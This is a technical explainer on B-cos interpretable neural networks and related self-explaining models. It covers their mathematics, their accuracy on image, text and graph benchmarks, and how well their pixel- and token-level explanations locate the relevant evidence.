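An ordinary unit can increase its output without turning its weights towards the input. If its weights grow from (1, 0) to (10, 0), its output for the input (3, 4) grows from 3 to 30. A B-cos unit divides its weights by their length, so scaling them has no effect. Its output for a given input is limited because it depends only on the input's length and the angle between the input and the weights. Later layers receive the outputs of earlier B-cos units, which are limited in the same way, so each image has a maximum score whatever the weights are.

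A bias could also raise a score without any contribution from the input, but B-cos networks for images have no biases in their layers. In 2023, Böhle and colleagues measured the effect of biases in small CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of normalisation layer, which rescale signals to stabilise training. With two of these kinds, the constant term b(x) accounted for most of the gap between the two highest class scores, so the pixel contributions alone would have missed most of why one class scored higher than the other.

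Training then has to reward large scores. Böhle and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, a loss function that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If the correct class has a score of z, its penalty is

ln(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a single unit supplies the score. For the input (3, 4) and weights (1, 0), the score is 1.8 and the penalty is 0.153. For weights (0.6, 0.8), the score is 5 and the penalty is 0.007. Because the weights have a fixed length and the unit has no bias, training can reduce the penalty only by turning the weights towards the input. For an incorrect class, the penalty is low when the score is large and negative, which happens when the weights point away from the input.

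This pressure weakens once the scores are high. Raising a score from 4.7 to 5 lowers the penalty by only about 0.002. If the network first divides every score by 10, the same increase lowers the penalty by about 0.011, nearly five times as much. Böhle and colleagues introduced this divisor, which they call the temperature, with CoDA Nets and kept it in B-cos networks.

B-cos networks also add a fixed constant, the same for every class, before turning scores into probabilities. For CIFAR-10 it is about −2.2, which gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% when its score is zero. Any higher probability has to come from evidence in the image. The constant doesn't affect which class ranks highest, and it isn't part of the scores that W(x) explains.

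The limit on each unit, the limit on the network and the collapse into W(x) all follow from algebra. So does the claim that a network reaches its maximum for an image only if every unit reaches its own. In the two-layer example, reaching the maximum score of 7.07 would require both first-layer units to have the weights (0.6, 0.8), apart from sign, and the second layer to weight them equally. But a first layer whose units all match one image would be of little use for any other. A real classifier has to compromise between thousands of images, and the algebra doesn't determine what that compromise will be.

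The evidence that trained weights align with meaningful patterns is experimental. In one demonstration, Böhle and colleagues trained a single unit on two tasks that involved separating a cluster of points from other points. The cluster was the same in both tasks, but the other points were in different places. With B = 1, the best weights differed considerably between the tasks because they depended on where the boundary between the classes had to run. With a large B, the weights were the same in both tasks and pointed at the shared cluster. An input then scored high only if it resembled the weights, so the weights could serve as a picture of the pattern the unit detected.

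Larger networks sometimes learned other solutions. Böhle and colleagues reported in 2023 that in one ResNet with B-cos layers, every class received large positive contributions from the edges of the image. The object in the photograph then lowered the scores of the wrong classes. This produced a low loss, and the contributions still summed to the class scores, but the explanation highlighted an edge instead of the object. Böhle and colleagues then changed the training targets so that the ideal score for a wrong class was zero instead of a large negative number. In the examples they show, the retrained network's explanations concentrate on the object.

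### MaxOut

Without an activation function, a network with B = 1 would be a single fixed linear model. To compare different values of B fairly, Böhle and colleagues therefore used MaxOut, a nonlinear step that works for all of them. It gives each unit two weight vectors, computes a B-cos output for each and passes on the larger.

Suppose a MaxOut unit has the weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), again with B = 2. For the input (3, 4), the outputs are 1.8 and 5, so the unit passes on 5 and uses the coefficients (0.6, 0.8). For the input (4, −3), the outputs are 3.2 and 0, so it passes on 3.2 and uses the coefficients 0.8 × (1, 0). The unit can respond to two patterns, but a large output still requires one of its weight vectors to align with the input, so the pressure towards alignment remains. The output is also still linear for each input, because the unit only chooses between two sets of coefficients,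 just as a ReLU unit only switches on or off.

ReLU would have met the same requirements, but Böhle and colleagues found MaxOut networks much easier to train. They suspect that some ReLU units switch off for every input early in training and stay off. But MaxOut roughly doubles the number of weights, so a gain in accuracy over a plain B-cos network may come partly from the extra weights.

### Colour encoding

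Digital images usually store a pixel as three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue. This is awkward for a network that can only multiply its input by coefficients. A black pixel is (0, 0, 0), so it contributes nothing whatever its coefficients are, and a network that wants large scores will favour bright areas. Böhle and colleagues therefore give every pixel six numbers:

(r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b)

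Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The six numbers always add up to 3, so dark and bright pixels have the same total signal. Pixels can still differ in vector length. A mid-grey pixel, with six values of 0.5, has a length of 1.22, while black and white each have a length of 1.73.

The second benefit of the six-number encoding is that every colour has its own direction, so a person can recover the colour from the coefficients. Aligned weights reproduce the direction of the input but can have any length. With the three-number encoding, a person couldn't use them to tell a nearly black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) from a bright red one (1, 0, 0), because both point the same way.

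The encoding also partly compensates for the lack of biases. With three-number pixels, a B-cos network, like a ReLU network without biases, would put a photograph and a dimmed copy in the same class. With six numbers, dimming raises 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b, so the input changes direction and the class can change too. The encoding also lets the network add a constant to a score. For example, if r and 1 − r both have a coefficient of 0.2, together they contribute 0.2 whatever the pixel's colour. Unlike a bias, this constant appears in the explanation, but as a contribution from pixels whose colour did not affect it.

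### How to draw an explanation

Each pixel has six numbers, so it makes six contributions to a class's score. Böhle and colleagues add these up to get one contribution per pixel. In the simplest visualisation, pixels with positive contributions are red and those with negative contributions are blue.

The more striking pictures in their papers show the coefficients in colour, leaving out every pixel whose contribution is zero or negative. For the remaining pixels, Böhle and colleagues rescale each pair of coefficients, such as those for r and 1 − r, so that the pair sums to 1. Coefficients of 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a red value of 0.75. If the rescaled green pair is 0.5 and 0.5 and the blue pair is 0.1 and 0.9, the pixel is brownish orange. Its opacity depends on the length of the vector formed by its six coefficients before rescaling, so pixels with small coefficients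 look faint.

The result often looks like the object cut out of the photograph, although the procedure never copies or masks the original image. This picture contains less information than the linear model it comes from, because it omits all evidence against the class and its opacity reflects the size of the coefficients instead of the contributions. Readers therefore can't recover the score from it. The red and blue map shows evidence both for and against the class.

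A contribution map that resembles the input may also merely copy the photograph. Böhle and colleagues checked for this in CoDA Nets by resetting the layers to random values one at a time, starting at the output. Judging by eye on example images, they found that the maps changed substantially with every reset, so the maps depended on what the network had learned as well as on the photograph.

### The effect of B on CIFAR-10

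In 2022 Böhle and colleagues trained the same nine-layer MaxOut network on CIFAR-10 with seven values of B. They measured accuracy and how well the explanations located objects. To test localisation, they arranged images of different classes in 3 × 3 grids and computed the contributions to the score of each class present. The localisation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls on the image of that class. Contributions spread evenly over the grid would score one ninth, or 11%. They built 500 grids from the images that the networks classified correctly and most confidently, so the test shows the explanations at their best.

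| B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% |
| 1.25 | 93.8% |
| 1.5 | 93.7% |
| 1.75 | 93.7% |
| 2 | 93.2% |
| 2.25 | 92.6% |
| 2.5 | 92.4% |

Accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5, though the differences up to B = 1.75 are too small to mean much, since 0.1 points is ten of the 10,000 test images. Networks with larger values of B had significantly higher localisation scores, and their coefficients for classes such as "horse" and "car" looked more like the objects. A plain network with B = 2 and no MaxOut reached 91.5%, compared with 93.2% with MaxOut. Published ResNets had reached between 91.2% and 93.6%, depending on their depth.

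The network with B = 1 uses MaxOut and no biases, so it is piecewise linear like a ReLU network. Its contributions add up exactly to the output, as they do for every other value of B, but its explanations were worse at locating objects than those at higher B. Completeness therefore can't explain the improvement, and alignment is the likely cause.

However, the experiment changed other constants along with B, so some of the effect credited to B may come from them. At higher values of B, the signal faded from layer to layer until the outputs reached zero, so Böhle and colleagues multiplied every layer's output by a fixed number, which rose from about 0.6 at B = 1 to 100 at B = 2.5. They also changed the temperature, from 0.001 to 1,000. The network is still linear for each input, but these constants affect how strongly training rewards alignment. In CoDA Nets, which have no exponent B, raising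 the temperature from 10 to 1,000 improved localisation and lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 93.2%.

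## B-cos networks for images, text and graphs

The CIFAR-10 experiments used tiny photographs, ten classes and a plain chain of nine layers. Researchers have since built B-cos versions of the larger networks people use in practice, first for photographs and later for text and graphs. These networks contain parts that a B-cos unit doesn't replace, such as normalisation and attention. The whole network reduces to W(x)x only if these parts are dynamically linear too.

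### Convolutional networks on ImageNet

In 2022 Böhle and colleagues converted four standard image architectures to B-cos networks and trained them from scratch on ImageNet. They replaced every convolutional and fully connected layer with B-cos units in MaxOut pairs and removed ReLU, max-pooling and the normalisation layers.

| Architecture | Conventional accuracy | B-cos accuracy |
|---|---|---|
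| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Three of the four lost between 1.1 and 1.9 percentage points. Training the B-cos DenseNet-121 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of 100, with a more careful schedule, brought it up to 74.4%. That matches the conventional network, but that network didn't get the extra training.

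### Normalisation without a constant term

Most modern networks depend on normalisation layers to train well, so in 2023 Böhle and colleagues worked out how to put them back. A normalisation layer computes

output = γ × (x − mean) / standard deviation + β

where γ and β are learned numbers. The kinds of normalisation differ mainly in which values they use for the mean and standard deviation. Batch normalisation, for example, takes them for each channel across a whole batch of images, while layer normalisation takes them across the values from a single image.

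Dividing by a standard deviation is highly nonlinear, but it still fits the form W(x)x. For the input (2, 6) with γ = 1 and β = 0, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the output is (−1, 1). The first output equals 0.25 × 2 − 0.25 × 6, a linear model with coefficients 0.25 and −0.25. An input with a different standard deviation would have different coefficients. Subtracting the mean adds no constant term because the mean is itself a weighted sum of the inputs.

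Two parts of the layer add a constant. One is β, which Böhle and colleagues set to zero. The other is the mean subtraction in batch normalisation, which after training uses an average stored during training instead of the mean of the current inputs. This average cannot be attributed to any pixel, so Böhle and colleagues remove the subtraction and keep only the division.

They trained eleven convolutional networks with these layers for 90 epochs. The table compares five of them with published conventional networks and with conventional networks that Böhle and colleagues trained without biases.

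| Architecture | Conventional | Conventional without biases | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4% | 69.6% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 73.4% | 76.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 71.4% | 76.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 75.0% | 75.6% |

All eleven B-cos networks were slightly less accurate than the published conventional networks, by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Nine of the eleven beat the conventional networks without biases, and Böhle and colleagues conclude that the missing biases account for the gap. But some of those bias-free baselines seem to have trained poorly. The ResNet-101 baseline reached only 70.1%, well below the smaller ResNet-50. Someone choosing between a B-cos network and a conventional one would keep the biases in the conventional one, so the first column is the right comparison for them.

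Training longer, for 600 epochs, with more varied images raised the accuracy of the B-cos ResNet-50 to 79.5% and the ResNet-152 to 80.2%. The ResNet-152 was the only B-cos network to pass 80%, and its conventional counterpart reached 82.3%. The gap was wider for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design whose training settings other researchers had carefully tuned. The B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 77.5%, five points below the conventional version.

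### Attention and position in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. If two tokens have the values 5 and 10 and an attention layer gives them the weights 0.8 and 0.2, the output is 4 + 2 = 6, and the contributions are 4 and 2. In matrix form, the layer computes

A(X)VX

where X holds the tokens, V is a fixed matrix that turns tokens into values, and A(X) holds the attention weights. The product A(X)V is the coefficient matrix, so attention is dynamically linear without any changes, provided that the explanation treats the attention weights for this input as fixed numbers.

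An attention layer contains four linear steps that B-cos units could replace. Three compute the queries, keys and values, and the fourth combines the results of several attention computations that run in parallel. Böhle and colleagues got the best results by converting only the fourth step. They suspect that ordinary queries and keys work better with the softmax that turns them into attention weights.

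Position is harder to fit in. Attention ignores the order of its tokens, so transformers add a learned vector to each patch to mark its place in the image. For a patch x with a position vector e, the network applies its coefficients to x + e, which gives

W(x + e) = Wx + We

The term We can't be attributed to any pixel, so the pixel contributions of a B-cos vision transformer don't add up to the class score, unlike those of a B-cos convolutional network. Böhle and colleagues found no sign that this made the explanations worse, and left designing a transformer without such vectors to future work.

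The cost in accuracy depended heavily on size:

| Vision transformer | Conventional | B-cos | Conventional with convolutional stem | B-cos with convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| Small | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 76.8% | 77.1% |
| Large | 75.8% | 75.1% | 77.9% | 77.8% |

The convolutional stem consists of four convolutional layers that process the image before the transformer does. With a stem, the two larger B-cos transformers performed as well as the conventional ones. The smallest transformer without a stem lost more than ten points.

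### The grid pointing game

Böhle and colleagues compared explanations across networks using a localisation test they call the grid pointing game, which they also used on CIFAR-10. The test uses 3 × 3 grids, so contributions spread evenly would score 11%.

The grid provides a right answer without anyone having to mark up images by hand. The test relies on the network recognising each photograph in the grid much as it would on its own, so the grids contain only photographs that the network classified correctly and confidently. The ImageNet evaluation also blurs each map slightly, because positive and negative contributions often sit side by side and the score counts only the positive ones.

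The 90-epoch convolutional B-cos networks scored between 85.6% and 93.4%. Integrated gradients scored between 42.5% and 63.0% on the same networks and between 21.1% and 27.4% on conventional ones. Most other post-hoc methods also did better on B-cos networks, so training for alignment helps other explanation methods too. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the activations of a late layer, came closest to the B-cos maps, but its maps are coarse and explain only the last part of the network.

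Longer training improved accuracy but worsened localisation. ResNet-50 gained 3.6 points of accuracy, but its score on the pointing game fell from 90.2% to 86.2%. ConvNeXt-Tiny scored only 69.6% on the pointing game.

Vision transformers needed a different version of the test. Each attention layer connects every patch with every other, so a grid of unrelated photographs is a much stranger input for a transformer than for a convolutional network, which processes small areas. Böhle and colleagues moved a window the size of one photograph across a 2 × 2 grid and ran the transformer at each position. An even spread scores 25% in this version. The transformers scored 69.8% to 74.6% without the convolutional stem and 86.5% to 87.4% with it. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the stem gives the first attention layers more meaningful features to compare, so they mix up fewer patches that merely look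 alike.

The localisation score depends partly on the many small contributions. It rose further when Böhle and colleagues counted only the 11,300 or so pixels with the largest contributions, about 2.5% of the grid. The pointing game counts small contributions from the wrong photograph as errors, but the researchers point out that these may be faithful, since that photograph may contain something that raised the class score.

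The linear form also holds for every unit inside the network, so the same method can show which pixels activated each one. In a DenseNet-121 from 2022, Böhle and colleagues found units in a middle layer that responded to wheels, faces or eyes in various sizes and colours, and several others that responded to watermarks. Watermarks are unrelated to the object in a photograph, but they help a classifier if they appear more often in some classes than in others. For close decisions, Böhle and colleagues subtracted one class's contributions from another's, which shows the parts of the image that favoured each class.

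### Converting trained networks

All these networks started from random weights. Training a large model that way can cost millions of dollars, so Arya and colleagues looked for a way to convert already trained networks into B-cos networks. They call this conversion B-cosification.

The first group of changes rewrites the network without altering what it computes. B-cos networks take six numbers per pixel instead of the usual three, because each colour value, such as r for red, is accompanied by its opposite, 1 − r. Standard preprocessing subtracts the average of each colour channel and divides by its standard deviation. After this step, the normalised value of 1 − r is the negative of the normalised value of r. Each colour weight in the first layer can therefore be replaced by half that weight for the colour and the negative of that half for its opposite. If the weight for red is 0.4 and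 the normalised red value is 1.5, the original layer gets 0.6 from red. The new layer has weights of 0.2 for red and −0.2 for its opposite, and gets 0.2 × 1.5 + (−0.2) × (−1.5) = 0.6.

As a side effect of this trick, a pixel of exactly average colour becomes six zeros in converted networks, so it contributes zero whatever its coefficients are. In networks trained from scratch, the six-number encoding had solved this problem for black pixels.

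ReLU can stay, because a ReLU unit is a MaxOut pair in which one weight vector is zero. The weights can also keep their original lengths. If a normalisation layer follows, a unit can't raise its output just by growing its weights, because doubling them also doubles the standard deviation that the layer divides by. Training therefore still favours weights that align with the input. Not every B-cos layer has a normalisation layer after it, and in a test on six vision transformers, rescaling the weights to length 1 improved the accuracy of five by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Arya and colleagues still left the weights unscaled in their main experiments.

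Setting B to 2 and removing the biases do alter the computation, so the network then needs fine-tuning (further training from its existing weights) to recover. Arya and colleagues tried raising B and shrinking the biases gradually, but making both changes in a single step worked about as well. They fine-tuned for 90 epochs and recorded when each network caught up with a B-cos network trained from scratch for the same length of time.

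| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Epochs to match training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 29 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 46 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 18 |
| Tiny vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 10 |
| Large vision transformer | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 66 |
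| Large vision transformer with stem | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | never |

Across the twelve networks in the study, conversion gave an average accuracy 2.5 points higher than training from scratch and reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster. Small transformers gained the most, and the tiny one recovered most of the ten points it had lost. The two largest transformers with stems never reached the accuracy of training from scratch when converted.

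Five converted networks were more accurate than the originals, but they had received twice as much training. When Arya and colleagues trained the conventional networks for another 90 epochs, only ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 were still more accurate in their converted form, by half a point or less. The other ten converted networks were 0.2 to 2.8 points less accurate than their conventional counterparts. The loss was larger for the best available network, ResNet-50 with the newer weights, which dropped from 80.9% to 77.3% and lost much of the gain from the better training recipe.

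The converted networks did about as well on the pointing game as networks trained from scratch. The converted ResNet-18 scored 87.6%, compared with 87.4% for the one trained from scratch and 21.4% for the original network's W(x)x. After one epoch, the explanations already looked much like those of a B-cos network.

Arya and colleagues also tested the effects of B and the biases separately. They fine-tuned the same trained ResNet-18 with different values of B. Localisation rose from 33.8% at B = 1 to 68.1% at 1.25, 84.2% at 1.5 and 87.4% at 2, while accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.6%. Because these networks started from the same weights and were about equally accurate, they are stronger evidence for the effect of B than the CIFAR-10 networks. With B = 2, keeping the biases limited ResNet-18's localisation to 46.8%, but it made almost no difference to ResNet-50 with the older weights,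 which scored over 92% either way.

Some details greatly affect the explanation but barely affect accuracy, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problems they cause. When Arya and colleagues put the stored average back into ResNet-18's batch normalisation, accuracy fell by half a point and localisation fell from 86.8% to 28.8%. In another run, they averaged the features over the image before the last layer instead of after it. Accuracy stayed at 71.5%, but localisation dropped to 63.8%. Each result comes from a single training run, though differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

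### CLIP

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a text into another, then measures how similar the two lists are. It can classify images without training on their classes (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image with phrases such as "A photo of a cow."

They converted the half of CLIP that processes images, a ResNet-50, and left the text half unchanged. Then they trained the converted half to reproduce the original's output, using either ImageNet or CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. Both are far smaller than the data used to train CLIP. The table compares the version trained on ImageNet with the original and with Text2Concept, a method that takes less compute and adds a single linear layer to an existing B-cos network to imitate CLIP.

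| Zero-shot task | Original CLIP | Converted CLIP | Text2Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60% | 59% | 52% |
| Pet breeds | 86% | 83% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 71% | 35% |
| Car models | 54% | 37% | 2% |
| Handwritten digits | 58% | 38% | 17% |

The converted model kept most of CLIP's ability on everyday photographs but lost much more of it on car models and digits, possibly because ImageNet has few such images. With training on CC3M, the model still reached only 35% on cars and 38% on digits.

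The explanation divides the similarity between an image and a phrase among individual pixels, so a user can type any phrase and see which parts of the picture match it. The first maps were diffuse because CLIP's last layer takes a weighted average of feature vectors from different parts of the image, including many that have little to do with the phrase. Arya and colleagues got much sharper maps by giving more weight to the vectors that best matched the phrase. However, the contributions in the sharper maps add up to this reweighted similarity, not the original one that CLIP uses to classify images.

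### Language models

Developers usually build a text classifier by fine-tuning a language model that has been trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. *B-cos LM* combines the conversion with this fine-tuning, so the model learns the task and adapts to B-cos units at the same time. The experiments cover BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which are all encoders, meaning they read a whole text at once and don't generate text.

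The conversion removes every bias, including those in attention and normalisation, and replaces the linear layers with B-cos units. It also removes the tanh function that BERT applies just before its final classification layer, because tanh made the explanations numerically unstable and less precise. B is 1.5 instead of 2. Multiplying the numbers that represent each token by their coefficients and adding the results gives that token's contribution to the prediction.

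The tests used three data sets: AG News (news stories in four topics), IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) and HateXplain (posts that may contain hate speech). On AG News and HateXplain, accuracy was within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. On IMDB, converting BERT lowered its accuracy from 94.06% to 89.85%.

Training the converted BERT for 20 epochs on unlabelled text and then 5 on the task recovered part of that loss, bringing the result to 91.75%. Without the extra stage on unlabelled text, the converted BERT needed about 3,700 training steps to reach its best result on IMDB, half as many as ordinary fine-tuning.

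*B-cos LM* uses three measures of faithfulness, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the most important tokens are masked. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain, so a lower number is better, and a negative one means that the probability rose. Both are averages over nine cut-offs, from the top 10% of tokens to the top 90%.

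The third measure, the sequence pointing game, adapts the grid test to text. It cuts passages from different classes to the same length, joins them in random order, and records the share of positive contributions that falls on the passage from the class being explained. An explanation that is the same for every class, such as raw attention weights, scores 50%.

The table compares the B-cos explanations with the best of six post-hoc methods on an ordinary BERT and the best of five on the converted BERT. The best method varies by row.

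| Data set and measure | Best post-hoc, ordinary BERT | Best post-hoc, B-cos BERT | B-cos explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, comprehensiveness | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| IMDB, comprehensiveness | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| HateXplain, comprehensiveness | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |
| AG News, sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.3 |
| IMDB, sufficiency (lower is better) | 2.4 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
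| HateXplain, sufficiency (lower is better) | 2.4 | −0.6 | −4.9 |
| AG News, pointing game | 84.5% | 79.3% | 87.9% |
| IMDB, pointing game | 71.3% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| HateXplain, pointing game | 67.2% | 65.0% | 77.6% |

The best competing method on AG News was DecompX, which tracks each token's share of the computation through the layers of a transformer. It scored 84.5% on the pointing game, 3.4 points below the B-cos explanation. On IMDB, an estimate of Shapley values for the ordinary BERT scored one point higher than the B-cos explanation, but the converted BERT scored higher still, at 76.7%, after 20 epochs of extra training.

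*B-cos LM* reports an average lead of 14.63 points in comprehensiveness over the best methods on the ordinary BERT, but that figure compares explanations of two different models. The lead averages 8.7 points over the best post-hoc method on the same converted BERT. On all three data sets, the conversion raised the comprehensiveness of LIME and lowered that of the Shapley estimate. The comparison on the converted BERT omits DecompX, which was tested only on the ordinary BERT.

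Explanations of the converted BERT scored much lower on the pointing game when they used gradients instead of the B-cos coefficients. The input × gradient method multiplies each input by its gradient, which in a B-cos network differs from the coefficient because it also includes how the cosines and attention weights would change with the input. This method scored between 48% and 54%, no better than raw attention, while the B-cos explanation of the same predictions scored between 70% and 88%.

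The human evaluation used 50 texts from AG News and HateXplain for which the ordinary and converted BERT predicted the same class. Five students of computer science or computational linguistics rated, from 1 to 5, how well they understood each explanation and how far they agreed with it. They rated the B-cos explanations higher on both questions than those from three strong post-hoc methods, and the differences were statistically significant. The students' agreement with the explanations is evidence of plausibility, while the three automatic measures are meant to test faithfulness.

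B-cos explanations were also fast to compute. In a test on 100 film reviews, they took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.76 for DecompX and 37 for the Shapley estimate, and used about an eighth as much memory as the alternative that used the least.

Raising B affected text models differently from image models. On HateXplain, comprehensiveness peaked at about B = 1.5 and then fell, because at higher values only a few tokens had contributions much above zero and the ranking of the rest became unreliable. A model that uses few tokens is also more likely to rely on misleading ones. Among test posts containing the word "black", 49% are labelled as hateful or offensive, but the ordinary BERT assigned 53% to that class, and the converted BERT assigned 57% at B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5. The converted model's explanations can help a developer notice this bias, although the conversion also made it worse.

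### Graphs

In a graph network, each node starts with a list of features, such as the type of an atom in a molecule. Each layer updates every node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Groß and colleagues built their B-cos version on the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which adds up the features of a node and its neighbours and passes the sum through a small neural network. They replaced this network with B-cos units.

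Their derivation requires the neighbours' features to be combined by a sum. Addition keeps the shares of different nodes separate, so each node's contribution can be followed back through the layers. Take a node b with neighbours a and c, two features per node, and a B-cos unit with the weights (1, 0) and B = 2:

| Node | Features | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| b | (2, 1) | 1.2 |
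| c | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Sum | (3, 4) | 1.8 |

The sum is (3, 4), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the weights, so the unit's coefficients are 0.6 and 0. Applying them to each node gives contributions that add up to the output of 1.8. Node c's contribution is zero, but it lowers the output by turning the sum away from the weights. Without it, the sum would be (3, 1), the cosine would rise to 0.95 and the output to 2.85. The contributions don't show this effect because it is already included in the coefficients applied to the other two nodes.

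Summing over a node's neighbours is sufficient for dynamic linearity, but an average or a maximum would also satisfy the definition. An average is a sum with smaller weights, and a maximum selects one of its inputs, as MaxOut does. Unlike either of them, a sum also distinguishes a node with two identical neighbours from a node with one.

Some graphs also have features on their connections, such as the type of a chemical bond. Groß and colleagues add these to the neighbours' features before summing. The contributions then add up to the output only if those from the connections are included, as with position vectors in a transformer.

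Groß and colleagues explain a prediction by adding up the contributions of each node's features and selecting the highest-ranking nodes. They test this method on datasets where the correct nodes are known. In one, each random graph contains one of two five-node motifs, and the network has to identify which. Another consists of handwritten digits split into patches, and the correct nodes are the patches that make up the digit. They built a third from molecules with a benzene ring that carries two halogen atoms. Its nine classes combine three halogens with three arrangements on the ring. A network can identify the halogen only from the atoms' features and the arrangement only from the connections, so it has to use both. The correct nodes are the ring's six carbon atoms and the two halogens.

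One measure is the Jaccard score, the number of nodes in both the explanation and the right answer divided by the number in either. If the right answer has eight atoms and an explanation picks eight, seven of them correct, it scores 7/9, or 0.78. The comparison methods were GSAT, a graph network that learns to use only part of the graph, and two post-hoc methods applied to an ordinary GIN, integrated gradients and GNNExplainer, which searches for the connections that matter most to a prediction.

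Groß and colleagues report that explanations from B-cos GINs matched the right answers better than those from all three rivals on the synthetic and chemical data. B-cos GINs also produced explanations orders of magnitude faster than post-hoc methods that run a search for each prediction. The researchers describe the losses in predictive accuracy as small. On some data sets, they couldn't reproduce GSAT's published accuracy with the networks they used, so the comparison may understate GSAT's performance.

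Some explanations of the digit images highlight patches in the corners, far from the digit. Groß and colleagues trace these contributions to the horizontal and vertical positions included in each patch's features. They are part of an exact sum but give no information about the digit's shape, which is a familiar weakness of contributions.

### Accuracy cost and explanation gain

The measures differ between the three kinds of data, so the table allows comparisons within a row but not between rows.

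| Data and network | Accuracy, conventional to B-cos | Explanation, best or main post-hoc rival to B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 from scratch | 76.1% to 75.9% | 26.9% to 90.2% on the grid pointing game, against integrated gradients on the conventional network |
| Photographs, large vision transformer with stem | 77.9% to 77.8% | 42.0% to 87.3% on the 2 × 2 version, against the same rival |
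| Text, BERT on AG News | Loss of about a point at most | 84.5% to 87.9% on the sequence pointing game, against DecompX |
| Text, BERT on IMDB | 94.1% to 89.9% | 71.3% to 70.3% on the same game, against estimated Shapley values |
| Graphs, GIN | Losses that Groß and colleagues call small | Closer match to known motifs than integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and GSAT |

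## Networks that generate the coefficients of a linear model

Some designs use a separate network, the generator, to produce the coefficients of the linear model that makes the prediction. The generator can be any network, with biases, normalisation and whatever activation functions suit the data, because the linear form comes only from the last step. The drawback is that ordinary training optimises only for accurate predictions, since the data contain no correct coefficients to learn from.

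### How a generator can hide the decision

Hammer and colleagues show the problem with an outcome that always equals x₁ + 3x₂. At (2, 4) the outcome is 14, and all of these linear models produce it:

| Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Constant term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 + 12 = 14 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 14 + 0 = 14 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 + 14 = 14 |
| 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

In the example, the model has coefficients 7 and 0. The generator receives both features, so it can compute 14 internally and divide by x₁ to get 7. If it does this for every input, its predictions are perfect wherever x₁ isn't zero, and the contributions always add up to the output. But x₂ seems to have no effect, even though it supplied 12 of the 14. If the generator instead produces a constant term of 14 and sets both coefficients to 0, neither feature seems to matter.

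B-cos networks have less freedom to do this because each unit can only rescale a fixed list of weights. A generator needs some other restriction, and the designs below differ mainly in which restriction they use.

### Self-explaining neural networks

The self-explaining neural network (SENN), which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, has the form

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The θs are the coefficients and the hs are the features, which can be the raw inputs. For images, where a single pixel means little, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer to use a few "concepts" as features. These can be filters designed by experts, distances to chosen examples, or the outputs of a second network that learns concepts during training.

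Learned concepts must keep enough information for another network to reconstruct the input, and a sparsity penalty discourages them from overlapping. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola display the training images with the highest values for each concept, and a person has to judge from these images what the concept means. In a network for handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent the diagonal strokes common in 7s.

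To restrict the generator, they penalise the difference between the coefficients and the gradient. With raw inputs as features, the gradient is

∂f/∂xⱼ = θⱼ(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ ∂θᵢ/∂xⱼ

The sum on the right is the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the coefficients. If the coefficients are constant near x, both this sum and the penalty are zero. In the example from Hammer and colleagues, the gradient is (1, 3) everywhere. The coefficients 7 and 0 differ from it by 6 and −3, which gives a penalty of about 6.7, while the coefficients 1 and 3 give a penalty of zero. For learned concepts, the penalty uses the chain rule to make the same comparison.

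The penalty can conflict with completeness. Suppose the outcome is x₁ × x₂, which is 8 at (2, 4). The gradient there is (4, 2), and using it as the coefficients gives contributions of 8 and 8, which sum to 16, twice the output. The coefficients can match the gradient only if the model also has a constant term of −8. Without a constant term, an exact match everywhere is possible only for functions whose output doubles when the input doubles, such as ReLU networks without biases. Most tasks therefore require a compromise during training.

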